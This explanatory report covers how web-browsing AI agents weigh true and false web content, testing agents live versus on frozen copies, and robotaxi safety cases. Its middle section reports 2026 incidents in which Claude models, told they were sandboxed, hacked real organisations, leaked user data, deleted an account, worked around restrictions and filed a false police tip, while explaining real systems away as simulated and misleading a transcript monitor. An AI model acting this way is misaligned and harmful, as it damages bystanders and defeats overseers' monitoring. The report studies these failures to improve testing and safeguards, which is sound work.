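| It attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
| Other, including confusion about dates | 6.6% |

The judges agreed unanimously on only 54.5% of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, problems finding the right page clearly outnumber cases where the model found the page but contradicted it. The model overrode its evidence in 123 cases, about 1% of all answers.

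Overrides made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, against 5.8–9.7% for the other models, but Gemini 3 Pro made few errors overall. The percentages imply about 28 overrides in its 2,100 answers, and between 18 and 31 for GPT-5, which was wrong more than twice as often.

These rates come mostly from questions about ordinary details, such as the date a Turkish district became independent of its neighbour. A model has little reason to doubt a page about such details. The rate for events as surprising as Maduro's capture could be much higher. Most of the questions also stated the current date, which users rarely do.

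### Why the cutoff is not a single date

The gap between a model's training and the present varies widely between companies. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a list on a personal website, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a cutoff of December 2025 and a release date of April 2026. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash a month later with a cutoff of January 2025, so its knowledge was 16 months out of date at release.

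A model's knowledge of a subject can be much older than its training cutoff, even when the stated cutoff is correct. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues gave models versions of the same Wikipedia articles from different months and measured how well the models predicted the text. The version a model predicts best shows roughly when its knowledge of those articles stops. For several models, this was years before the official cutoff. One reason is that new crawls of the web contain many old pages. Another is that deduplication software misses copies that differ slightly, so an old version of an article may appear many times in the training data and the newest version only once.

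People also keep writing about an event for years, so training data has less about the last few months before the cutoff. It may include a million pages with the result of an old election, but only three about a tax rule that changed a month before the cutoff.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tried a simpler measurement. They gave models the start of a sentence such as "In 2021 there" and looked at whether the likeliest next word was in the past tense ("was") or the present or future ("is", "will"). The first date at which the past tense loses its lead shows where the model places the present. The table gives their results for four of the 13 models they tested.

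| Model | Official end of training data | Estimate from Wikipedia versions | Estimate from verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | September 2020 | March 2020 | July 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | January 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | April 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | January 2029 |

Across all 13, the verb-tense estimate missed the official date by an average of nine months, compared with 2.7 years for the Wikipedia method. Van Adrichem and colleagues treat this as an improvement, and it is one for anyone trying to recover a cutoff that a company hasn't published. But a gap in the third column isn't necessarily an error. Llama 3.1's verb tenses can point to 2023 while its knowledge best matches the 2019 version of Wikipedia. The Wikipedia date may matter more for an agent, because the agent will give confident answers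 about things that changed between the two dates.

The usual remedy is to put today's date in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 that they had trained with a date in its prompt. They told it the current year was 1900, then 1901, and so on up to 2250. When asked what year it was, the model gave the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The best of the other models they tried, Qwen3.5 27B, always gave the stated year and used matching tenses 53.3% of the time.

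Choosing a verb tense is very different from deciding whether to believe a news report, and all of these models are small. Still, the result suggests that an agent may give the correct date but reason as if it were earlier, so checking only that it knows the year is a weak test.

### Believing a false page

Making a model readier to believe the web also makes it readier to believe false claims. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote an article on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He invented a championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. The article took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), and within a day ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating the claim, with Claude the only exception.

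The page contained no instructions to an AI system, so a filter for planted instructions would have found nothing. The models looked something up and reported it, as their users wanted.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that almost nobody had ever searched for this topic, so a new page could easily dominate it. Germain repeated the trick with an article about traffic police who are good at hula-hooping. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* records that when a podcast host searched for the subject while interviewing him, Google's summary described two of his imaginary officers.

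Setting this test beside Wired's shows how differently the same products can fail.

| Chatbot | Capture of Maduro (true) | Hot-dog championship (false) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Denied it | Repeated it |
| Gemini | Answered correctly | Repeated it |
| Claude | Knew nothing of it, then searched and corrected itself | Did not repeat it |

ChatGPT rejected the true news of Maduro's capture and accepted the false hot-dog championship, so a general tendency to doubt or trust web pages cannot explain both errors. It had years of text in which Maduro was president, but nothing that contradicted the championship. A model that weighs a page against what it already knows will tend to reject true but surprising news and accept false trivia. One question per test is too few to rank the products, which may also have changed between January and February. Claude may have recognised the hot-dog page as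 false, or its search may have ranked the page lower.

The same trick has more serious commercial uses. In the Scientific American interview, Germain described misleading health claims based on a fake company study. He also mentioned research finding that in roughly 44% of searches for the best product of some kind, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. An agent with permission to buy could purchase a product because of such a post.

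The pro-Russian Pravda network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested ten chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. A study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* later that year found that chatbots repeated the false claims in only 5% of answers and cited the network's sites in 8%, mostly where reliable coverage was scarce. NewsGuard's prompts included leading questions, which may explain some of the difference. Both results fit the pattern in the hot-dog case, where a false page is most likely to be repeated when few other pages cover its subject.

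### How the two errors trade off

Suppose an agent reads that something startling has happened, and that before reading anything it would have given such an event a probability of 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that each report is 20 times likelier to appear if the event is real than if it isn't. The numbers are invented. If the reports are independent, meaning that each outlet checked the story for itself, then after n of them:

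**odds that the event is real = (1 / 999) × 20ⁿ**

One report raises the probability to about 2%, two raise it to 29%, and three raise it to 89%. An agent can therefore reasonably doubt the first report and wait for a third.

If the second and third reports only copy the first, they add no evidence, because they would have appeared whether or not the first was true. The probability stays at about 2%. The agent may see the same headline and facts on three sites whether the reports are copied or independent.

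The trade-off arises when the agent needs a rule for deciding whether to believe a report. Suppose each of several news sites has a 60% chance of reporting a real event within an hour and a 3% chance of reporting a false rumour, so that a report is again 20 times as likely if the event is real. The last column shows what happens if one person wrote all the pages.

| The agent believes the story after | Real events missed in the first hour | False rumours believed | Forgeries believed, if one author wrote every page |
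|---|---|---|---|
| 1 report from 3 sites | 6% | 9% | 100% |
| 2 reports from 3 sites | 35% | 0.3% | 100% |
| 3 reports from 3 sites | 78% | 0.003% | 100% |
| 2 reports from 6 sites | 4% | 1.2% | 100% |

With three sites, every change to the rule that reduces one error increases the other. Checking six sites and requiring two reports reduces both errors compared with checking three and accepting a single report. Reducing both requires more independent evidence, which takes time to collect and may not be available an hour after a raid.

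None of the rules helps against the forger. Raising the threshold from one report to three makes the agent miss most real events, and the forger only has to create two more pages.

### Why independence is easy to fake

A web author has little control over how surprising a claim is or over an established newspaper's record, but can much more easily make one source look like several. The author can register five domains, have a language model write the story in five styles, and give each site a different name and staff. The agent sees five texts that agree, but can't see who paid for the domains.

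Honest publishers create the same confusion without meaning to. Newspapers reprint agency reports, and smaller sites copy the newspapers. CJR's March 2025 comparison of eight AI search tools, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, found that they often cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. In the first hours after a real event, dozens of accurate reports may rest on one announcement. An agent that discounted every copy would resist forgeries better, but it would take longer to accept that Maduro had been captured.

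After Germain's success, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article naming herself the hot-dog champion, but it did not displace him. He told Scientific American that the main reason was probably the number of other pages that mentioned his claim. One of those pages was his own BBC article, which explained that the claim was untrue. If he is right, the debunking helped the false claim, because the system gave weight to repetition and too little weight to what the pages said.

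Asking a second chatbot is not an independent check either, because both may rely on the same wrong page. BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but some models answered with the 10–12% given in English sources. Suzgun and colleagues found similar wrong substitutions in chatbots from all four companies they tested, and suspect a shared weakness in how search tools handle Hindi.

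Better evidence comes from sources that would be hard for a forger to control together. If the governments in Washington and Caracas both say that Maduro is in US custody, a forger would have had to get into both official websites to fake it. For a shop, such sources might be a company register and the buyer's own bank records. In Zscaler's test with a fake cryptocurrency site, no model accepted the fake when it also had the real site to compare. This check works only where a real site exists, so it can't settle claims about hot-dog champions, who have no official register.

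### Measuring both errors together

ChatGPT's reply to Wired would have been excellent if the user had made the story up. Suzgun and colleagues also tested how models handle false details by altering one detail in questions about real news, for instance by crediting the Heritage Foundation with another organisation's figure. Each model got 100 such questions. The options included "Insufficient information to answer", and the models earned credit for abstaining. The first column below comes from the main test in all six languages, so it is only a rough baseline.

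| Model | Ordinary news questions answered correctly | False premises spotted | False-premise questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 did little better than chance, which is about 17% with six options. It scored low at spotting false premises, yet in January ChatGPT confidently denied that Maduro had been captured. This is probably because the altered details were plausible and the capture of a president was not. As with the hot dogs, the models accepted small falsehoods that fit what they had already learned.

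Claude and Gemini often detected the false detail but still chose a wrong answer. Grok 4 detected fewer false details but answered more questions correctly, which Suzgun and colleagues attribute to better retrieval. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two members of the team, treats detecting a falsehood and answering correctly as separate abilities. A model that flags the false detail and then answers badly is still safer than one that answers as if the detail were true, because the user has been warned.

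A model that replied "that didn't happen" to everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of false premises, but it would also have denied Maduro's capture. A test made up only of true news would instead reward a model that believes every page. A developer who reports only one of these scores leaves out the risk that the other test measures.

The table gives some reason for hope. Grok 4 gave the most correct answers to both ordinary and false-premise questions, and GPT-5 gave the fewest to both, so a model can do well on true news without giving more wrong answers when the premise is false. But Grok 4 also failed to spot 41% of the false premises, about twice the share that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude missed. The four products differ in many other ways, and nobody in these studies changed one thing about an agent and measured the effect on both errors, which is the experiment a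 developer would need. These models now have newer successors, which may do better.

Such an experiment could pair each surprising true event with an invented one of the same kind, and vary how many pages report each event and how many of those pages are copies. The true events must be new to the model, which is hard to arrange because knowledge differs between models. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) deals with this by marking events as outdated for particular models. For example, it lists six models that had no knowledge of Myanmar's junta ending its state of emergency in July 2025.

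The results would still go out of date even though the model stayed the same. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with a training cutoff of January 2026, so it was about five months behind. If a company still ran the same weights in June 2027, the model would be 17 months behind, and many more true pages would contradict what it had learned. In the harm formula, the share of visits to such pages rises steadily as the model ages and jumps after an event like the raid on Caracas.

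An agent doesn't always have to decide whether a report is true. If a user wants a flight to a city where two unfamiliar sites have just reported a coup, the agent can tell the user which sites reported it and hold a refundable ticket until better evidence arrives. Believing a false report is rarely as harmful as dismissing a true one, or the reverse, so the evidence required should depend on the action. An agent needs much stronger evidence to make a payment that nobody can reverse than to answer a question about hot dogs.

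## Testing agents on the live internet: Anthropic's incidents of 2026

Developers can test a browsing agent on the live web or on a frozen copy. A live test uses the real operating environment, which creates three problems. Nobody can repeat the test exactly, because some pages will have changed by the next run. The agent may find the answers to the test questions online. And anything it submits, buys or deletes can affect real people.

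In a frozen copy of the web with no internet connection, the pages stay the same, the tester can remove any that give away answers, and an order placed in a fake shop has no real effect. But the agent never encounters the latest redesigns, news or planted instructions. In 2026 Anthropic had trouble with both sealed and live tests. Some tests that it believed were sealed off turned out to be connected to the internet, and in an exercise on real web pages, an agent sent a false tip to a police website.

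### Sealed tests with an open connection

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

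In August the company found a fourth incident, dating from January, among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found no other case as serious.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of text. The model's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access and did not specify which systems were off limits. It had access because of a configuration error that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, had noticed.

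| Model | What it took the real systems for | What it did to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that belonged to the exercise | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
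| Internal research model | Targets set up for other contestants | Got into one organisation's systems and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Changed a system's settings and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |

These models had instructions to attack a target, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. The incidents therefore provide little information about how often an agent would do harm while booking a train, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are still relevant to browsing agents because they show that a model can have plenty of evidence that it is on the real internet and still act as if nothing there were real.

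The Opus 4.6 run might have ended harmlessly if the model had been able to give up. It had accidentally cut itself off from its target, so it tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run. The internal research model also lost its target, in its case because the machine shut down on schedule. Researchers later replayed that run with a working exit and a promise of no penalty, and the model always quit within four turns of discovering the loss.

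### How Mythos 5 explained away the evidence

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated. In September it largely withdrew this explanation in a much longer assessment, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thought their reasoning had been biased towards carrying on with the task.

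The main evidence comes from the Mythos 5 run, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. Researchers took each output the model had received from the systems it was using, showed it in isolation to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the original run, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in its written reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as part of a simulation in 72% and did not address the question in the remaining 27%.

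The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original run, because the researchers asked the fresh copies a direct question that nobody had asked the original. But excluding the 27% makes little difference, since the model chose "simulation" about 98% of the times it took a position. More seriously, the copies saw none of the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access. Part of the gap may come from the model trusting what its developer had told it, which developers generally want.

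Trust in the instructions does not fully explain the model's behavior, though. The researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, added signs that the system was real, and let the model continue. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It gave up that route completely only when the output included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

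Reminders also lost their effect quickly. When the researchers told Mythos 5 to deal only with systems named in its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. A browsing agent may read dozens of pages between the user's request and the payment page. If reminders lose their effect in the same way there, a warning at the start of the task will offer little protection by the end.

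The internal research model's decision to stop after realising that its target was real may have been luck. When the researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. In July, Anthropic had noted that this model, the newest of the three then under review, was the only one to stop after such a realisation, and thought this might mean that more advanced models respond better. A single live run cannot show how often a model would stop, because the tester sees only one outcome before the web changes.

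### Whether the date misled them

A date later than the model's training, like the one Gemini 3 rejected, played some part in two of the four incidents. Mythos 5 concluded that its environment must be staged partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It also failed to recognise the authorities that issued the websites' genuine security certificates. The internal research model, running in June 2026, considered whether it was inside a "future-dated, hermetically sealed replica" of the internet.

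Dates cannot explain the other two cases. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and attacked it on the assumption that it had permission, while the early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. Even for Mythos 5, the date may have been one of several convenient arguments for continuing. Anthropic's published experiments don't include a replay in which only the date changed, so it is unclear whether the model would have stopped if the date had been in 2025.

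Anthropic suggests that training may be another cause, because much of it takes place on simulated websites and may teach a model to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used the fact that a site was fake to justify reckless or dishonest behaviour. For example, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card without clear permission, on the grounds that it was in a sandbox (a sealed test environment). It was correct, but the same habit would be dangerous when buying from a real website.

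### A false tip about a murder

In the police incident of 18 July 2026, which involved no hacking, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carrying them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site that collects tips. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, reports that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

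The tip never reached investigators, because the site's records had it marked as spam. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), by which time 81 days had passed. The spam label prevented harm, but it also made the mistake less likely to be noticed. A website owner cannot easily tell that a strange submission came from an AI test, so the tester has to catch such mistakes.

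This model could cause trouble without being confused about reality, because its job was to think of something to do on a page and do it, and the obvious thing to do with a tip form is to send a tip. Choosing pages at random gives a fair sample of the web, but it also means that nobody has checked the pages beforehand, and some of them have forms that go to police forces, hospitals and tax offices.

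Anthropic disclosed the tip in a report on 9 October. Fortune also describes another case from the report, in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic attributed most of the reported incidents to "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete its task works around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

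### Answers that leak into the test

A live test can also go wrong even if the agent changes nothing, because the web may contain the test's answers. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an agent's search turns up material derived from the test. They ran three Perplexity search agents on three well-known question sets and checked the logs for copies of those sets hosted on Hugging Face.

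The agents found a copy with answers for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. In one log, the agent worked out its own answer, then found the official one and used that instead. The agents also found copies with answers for about 1% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% of those in GPQA, which tests graduate-level science.

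To check whether the leaked questions were easier than the rest, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Because the leak affected so few questions, it could have raised the total score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point, but Han and colleagues note that a single point can change the ranking of the top models.

Blocking one website doesn't solve the problem, because people also copy test questions into papers and blogs. When the researchers limited the search to pages from before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. Later pages had evidently helped, but how much is uncertain because the filter relies on dates that some pages lack. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read the site's previews.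 The amount of leakage therefore depends on the search tool as well as the model.

Older tests may have leaked more because people have had longer to copy them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found leaks in every set of questions it examined. Agents could find answers online to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an early set of medical exam questions.

Answers also leak from tests designed for web search. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected two of the model's BrowseComp scores after improving its software for detecting "unintended solutions".

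| Set-up | Newly flagged answers | What Anthropic did | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents working together | 11 | Blocked the leaks and ran the questions again; 8 answers were still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| One agent | 3 | Marked them wrong without running them again | 83.97% | 83.73% |

Each correction is three questions out of 1,266. The eight answers that survived show why leaks are hard to score. An agent that sees a leaked answer might have found it honestly anyway, so marking every leaked answer wrong can underrate the agent, and marking them all right can overrate it. The corrections cover only the leaks that the software recognised, and its earlier version had missed some.

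Leaks could distort safety tests in the same way. Suppose a tester builds a fraudulent shop to see whether agents will pay, and someone writes a blog post about it. An agent that finds the post may pass the test by refusing to pay, but it could still fall for a real fraud that nobody has written about.

### A fixed library of pages

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma et al., 2026) replaces the web with a fixed library of 100,195 documents to make search tests repeatable. OpenAI's o3 model, given each BrowseComp question and its answer, looked for pages supporting each clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and searching for anything missing. The finished test has 830 questions, with an average of six supporting documents and 76 distractors per question. The distractors come from Google searches on parts of the question.

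The researchers could then change the search tool while keeping the pages and the model the same. The table shows results for GPT-5, along with the score they report for it using Google.

| Search tool | Pages available | GPT-5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | Fixed library | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches meaning | Fixed library | 70.1% |
| Google | Live web | 59.9% |

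Switching search tools changed the score by 14 points, so a developer who tests an agent with one search tool and sells it with another has tested a different system from the one being sold. The live score falls between the two library scores, which suggests that the library is neither much easier nor much harder than the web. But an agent can get similar scores in both settings while failing in different ways, and leaked answers may have raised the live score.

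Building the library also removed some of the web's difficulties. The researchers dropped 137 questions because each required at least one page that their software could not fetch. Yang and colleagues traced about half of their agent's failures on live sites to access and environment problems, so a library of pages that download cleanly leaves out a common kind of failure. The library also contains no forms, so testers cannot use it to find out whether an agent would send a false tip to the police.

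### Sold for the live web, tested off it

Anthropic sells an agent that works in Chrome on the live web, but it has suspended live access for its internal evaluations. The suspension protects bystanders from test runs, but it also means a new model may first encounter an unfamiliar kind of page while working for a customer. Although the product has safeguards that the cybersecurity tests lacked, it may also have the customer's passwords and payment card.

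More realistic copies would help only up to a point, because models often detect that they are in a copy. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

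The results therefore do not show how the newer models would behave if they thought the situation was real. They might behave better, because they would have no excuse for recklessness. A model could also behave worse outside a test if it behaved well in the test because it suspected someone was watching. Anthropic says it is cautious about applying the results to the real world, and in July it called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

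One compromise is to let the agent read the live web but have the browser software block anything that would submit a form, send a message or make a payment. This would have stopped the tip to the Philadelphia police. The block has to be outside the model, because the model in the government website case failed to stop before submission. The tester would not see what happens after a submission, but could test that part on sites whose owners have agreed to take part. Reading can still cause harm, since some sites cancel a subscription or confirm a booking when someone opens a link.

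Live tests also need monitoring while they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model unexpectedly gaining internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. What a monitor reads affects how much it flags. A separate Anthropic monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning but kept the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

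Leaked answers are easier to deal with. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* recommends private or newly generated questions, and search logs that outsiders can inspect. *GISA* (2026) has one set of questions with stable answers and another whose answers its makers update periodically. A model may have learned the stable answers from recent training data, so the second set better tests whether it can search. But the updates make scores from different months harder to compare.

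A developer can partly get around this by keeping an old model as a reference. Let S(model, month) be a model's score on a live test. If the developer tested the old model in June and the new one in December, the difference between the two scores has two parts:

**S(new, Dec) − S(old, Jun) = [S(new, Dec) − S(old, Dec)] + [S(old, Dec) − S(old, Jun)]**

The first bracket is the difference between the models on the same web, and the second is the effect of six months of changes to the web on a fixed model. Suppose the old model scored 60% in June and 50% when the developer ran it again in December, while the new model scored 64% in December. The new model is 14 points better on the December web, and changes to the web lowered the old model's score by 10 points. Comparing the new model's December score with the old model's June score would show a gain of only four points. Each score also varies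 by chance, so the developer needs enough runs to tell a real change from noise.

The same method can measure how far a frozen copy has drifted from the web. The developer runs one model on the same tasks in both places at regular intervals, with submissions blocked on the live side. If the results diverge over time, the copy is out of date. TimeWarp includes six versions of each site. A developer could similarly keep copies from several dates and see how much the results vary between them, as a supplement that takes fewer resources. Some tests still need live access, so a developer that has switched it off altogether cannot measure the gap until it finds a safe way to restore some.

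## How automated driving makes a safety argument for roads it does not control

Robotaxi companies also sell a service in surroundings they do not control. Road crews close lanes, police officers stop traffic and storms flood streets, often without the company knowing in advance. Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, runs driverless cars in 15 US metropolitan areas. California requires robotaxi companies to submit a safety case before they deploy their cars, so engineers and regulators have had to decide what a company can claim about an open road in that argument.

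### Writing the domain down

The safety case starts from the operational design domain, which California's rules define by conditions such as area, road type, speed and weather. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) lists these conditions for its cars in California.

| Condition | Waymo's domain in California |
|---|---|
| Roads | All types, including freeways, rural roads, car parks and driveways |
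| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no driverless trips with widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | Day and night |
| Area | The approved parts of the state, shown on a map |

Some competitors have had much narrower domains. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' list, *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*, WeRide could test only by day, in no more than light rain, and at up to 50 mph. Zoox was limited to parts of two cities and a maximum speed of 40 or 45 mph.

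Waymo describes its operating domain so broadly that the description reveals little about where its cars go on a given day. Waymo also says it may restrict its cars at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather, but it does not list these restrictions. Apart from the map, the description was the same in August 2026 as in March 2025, although Waymo had meanwhile kept its cars away from some roads at risk of flooding.

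California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires the company to test for at least 50,000 miles across the domain, certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it, and update its maps continually as the physical surroundings change. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

### Leaving the domain

If conditions move outside the permitted range, a Waymo car should reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means a controlled stop in a safe place. The California DMV requires each company to describe how its cars do this, for example by moving out of the traffic lanes first.

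A car can do this only if its software recognises the danger and gives it enough weight. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. As a temporary remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles away from faster roads when flooding was likely, according to its filing with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In November it paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, as Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The remedy covered only faster roads, so it may not have applied to those streets.

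Closed freeway lanes caused more trouble. The first two rows of the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the November figures come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars passed closure signs and entered planned roadworks | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handle closures |
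| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks | Waymo restricted freeways again, installed new software from 16 June and began to return on 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more incidents in closed lanes | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November |
| Late November | Waymo recalled all 4,488 vehicles | The cars stay off freeways until Waymo has a better remedy |

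None of the last eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV still called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo then also stopped freeway trips in its other markets, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

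According to Waymo's report, the cars in the May incidents either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave priority to avoiding some other hazard. Excluding closed lanes from the domain would not have helped, because a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane can't obey a rule against entering one. Waymo instead excluded all freeways, which a car can identify from its map, although this also rules out many safe journeys.

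### Hazards that nobody has listed

In the flood incident, the sensors worked and the car still did the wrong thing. The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this kind of failure. Engineers call the subject SOTIF, from the title's initials. It concerns risks that remain when nothing has broken, because the specification was incomplete or the system performs too poorly in some situation.

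The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The examples in the table are illustrations, with the web added for comparison.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Road: light rain. Web: a cookie notice the agent can close | Road: floodwater, after April 2026. Web: a size filter that sometimes fails to apply |
| Unknown | Road: an odd vehicle that the car would handle well. Web: a new layout that the agent would handle well | Road: a hazard no engineer has thought of. Web: an attack no tester has thought of |

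Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups. They look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun or a missing road marking, that expose a weakness in the system. Finding one turns an unknown hazard into a known one. Developers can then improve the system, restrict what it does or hand control to a person, and test whether the scenario is still hazardous. According to *What is SOTIF*, a guide from the engineering software company Ansys, the priority is to discover the unknown hazards.

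The developer can also be wrong that it has fixed a hazard. Waymo knew about the problem with closed lanes by April, and its return to freeways in June implies that it thought the new software had fixed it. The autumn incidents showed that closed lanes were still a hazard.

Developers cannot test scenarios that nobody has identified, so they have to estimate the remaining risk from experience. ISO devotes a chapter to this estimate. If a car drives a long way in varied conditions and meets very few new hazards, any still undiscovered are probably rare, at least on similar roads.

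### Indicators for a failing assumption

A safety case can also become wrong after approval. UL 4600 (UL, 2023), a standard for building and evaluating safety arguments for autonomous vehicles, requires safety performance indicators, which connect the argument to data from the road. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that each indicator compares a measurement from real use with a threshold, and that a particular claim in the argument holds only while the measurement stays on the right side of that threshold.

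Suppose a safety case claims that cars rarely enter closed lanes. The indicator could be the number of entries per million freeway miles, with a threshold of one. If the rate rises above one, the company knows the claim has failed, even if nobody has been hurt. An indicator based on crashes would have missed all eleven of Waymo's autumn incidents.

Indicators are harder to build for a browsing agent than for a car. When a car enters a closed lane, the cones and workers around it make the error obvious, and often somebody films it. If a misleading page persuades an agent to buy the wrong vacuum cleaner, the purchase looks ordinary in the log. The developer could count pages flagged by a classifier, returned orders, or purchases the user rejects at the last step. A rise in any of these would be a reason to investigate, but a steady count could mean either that attacks had not increased or that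 they had become harder to spot.

### What a clean record proves

If the chance of failure in each trial is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A run of 3,000 clean trials supports a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. A claim of at most 1 in a million needs about three million clean trials. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n.

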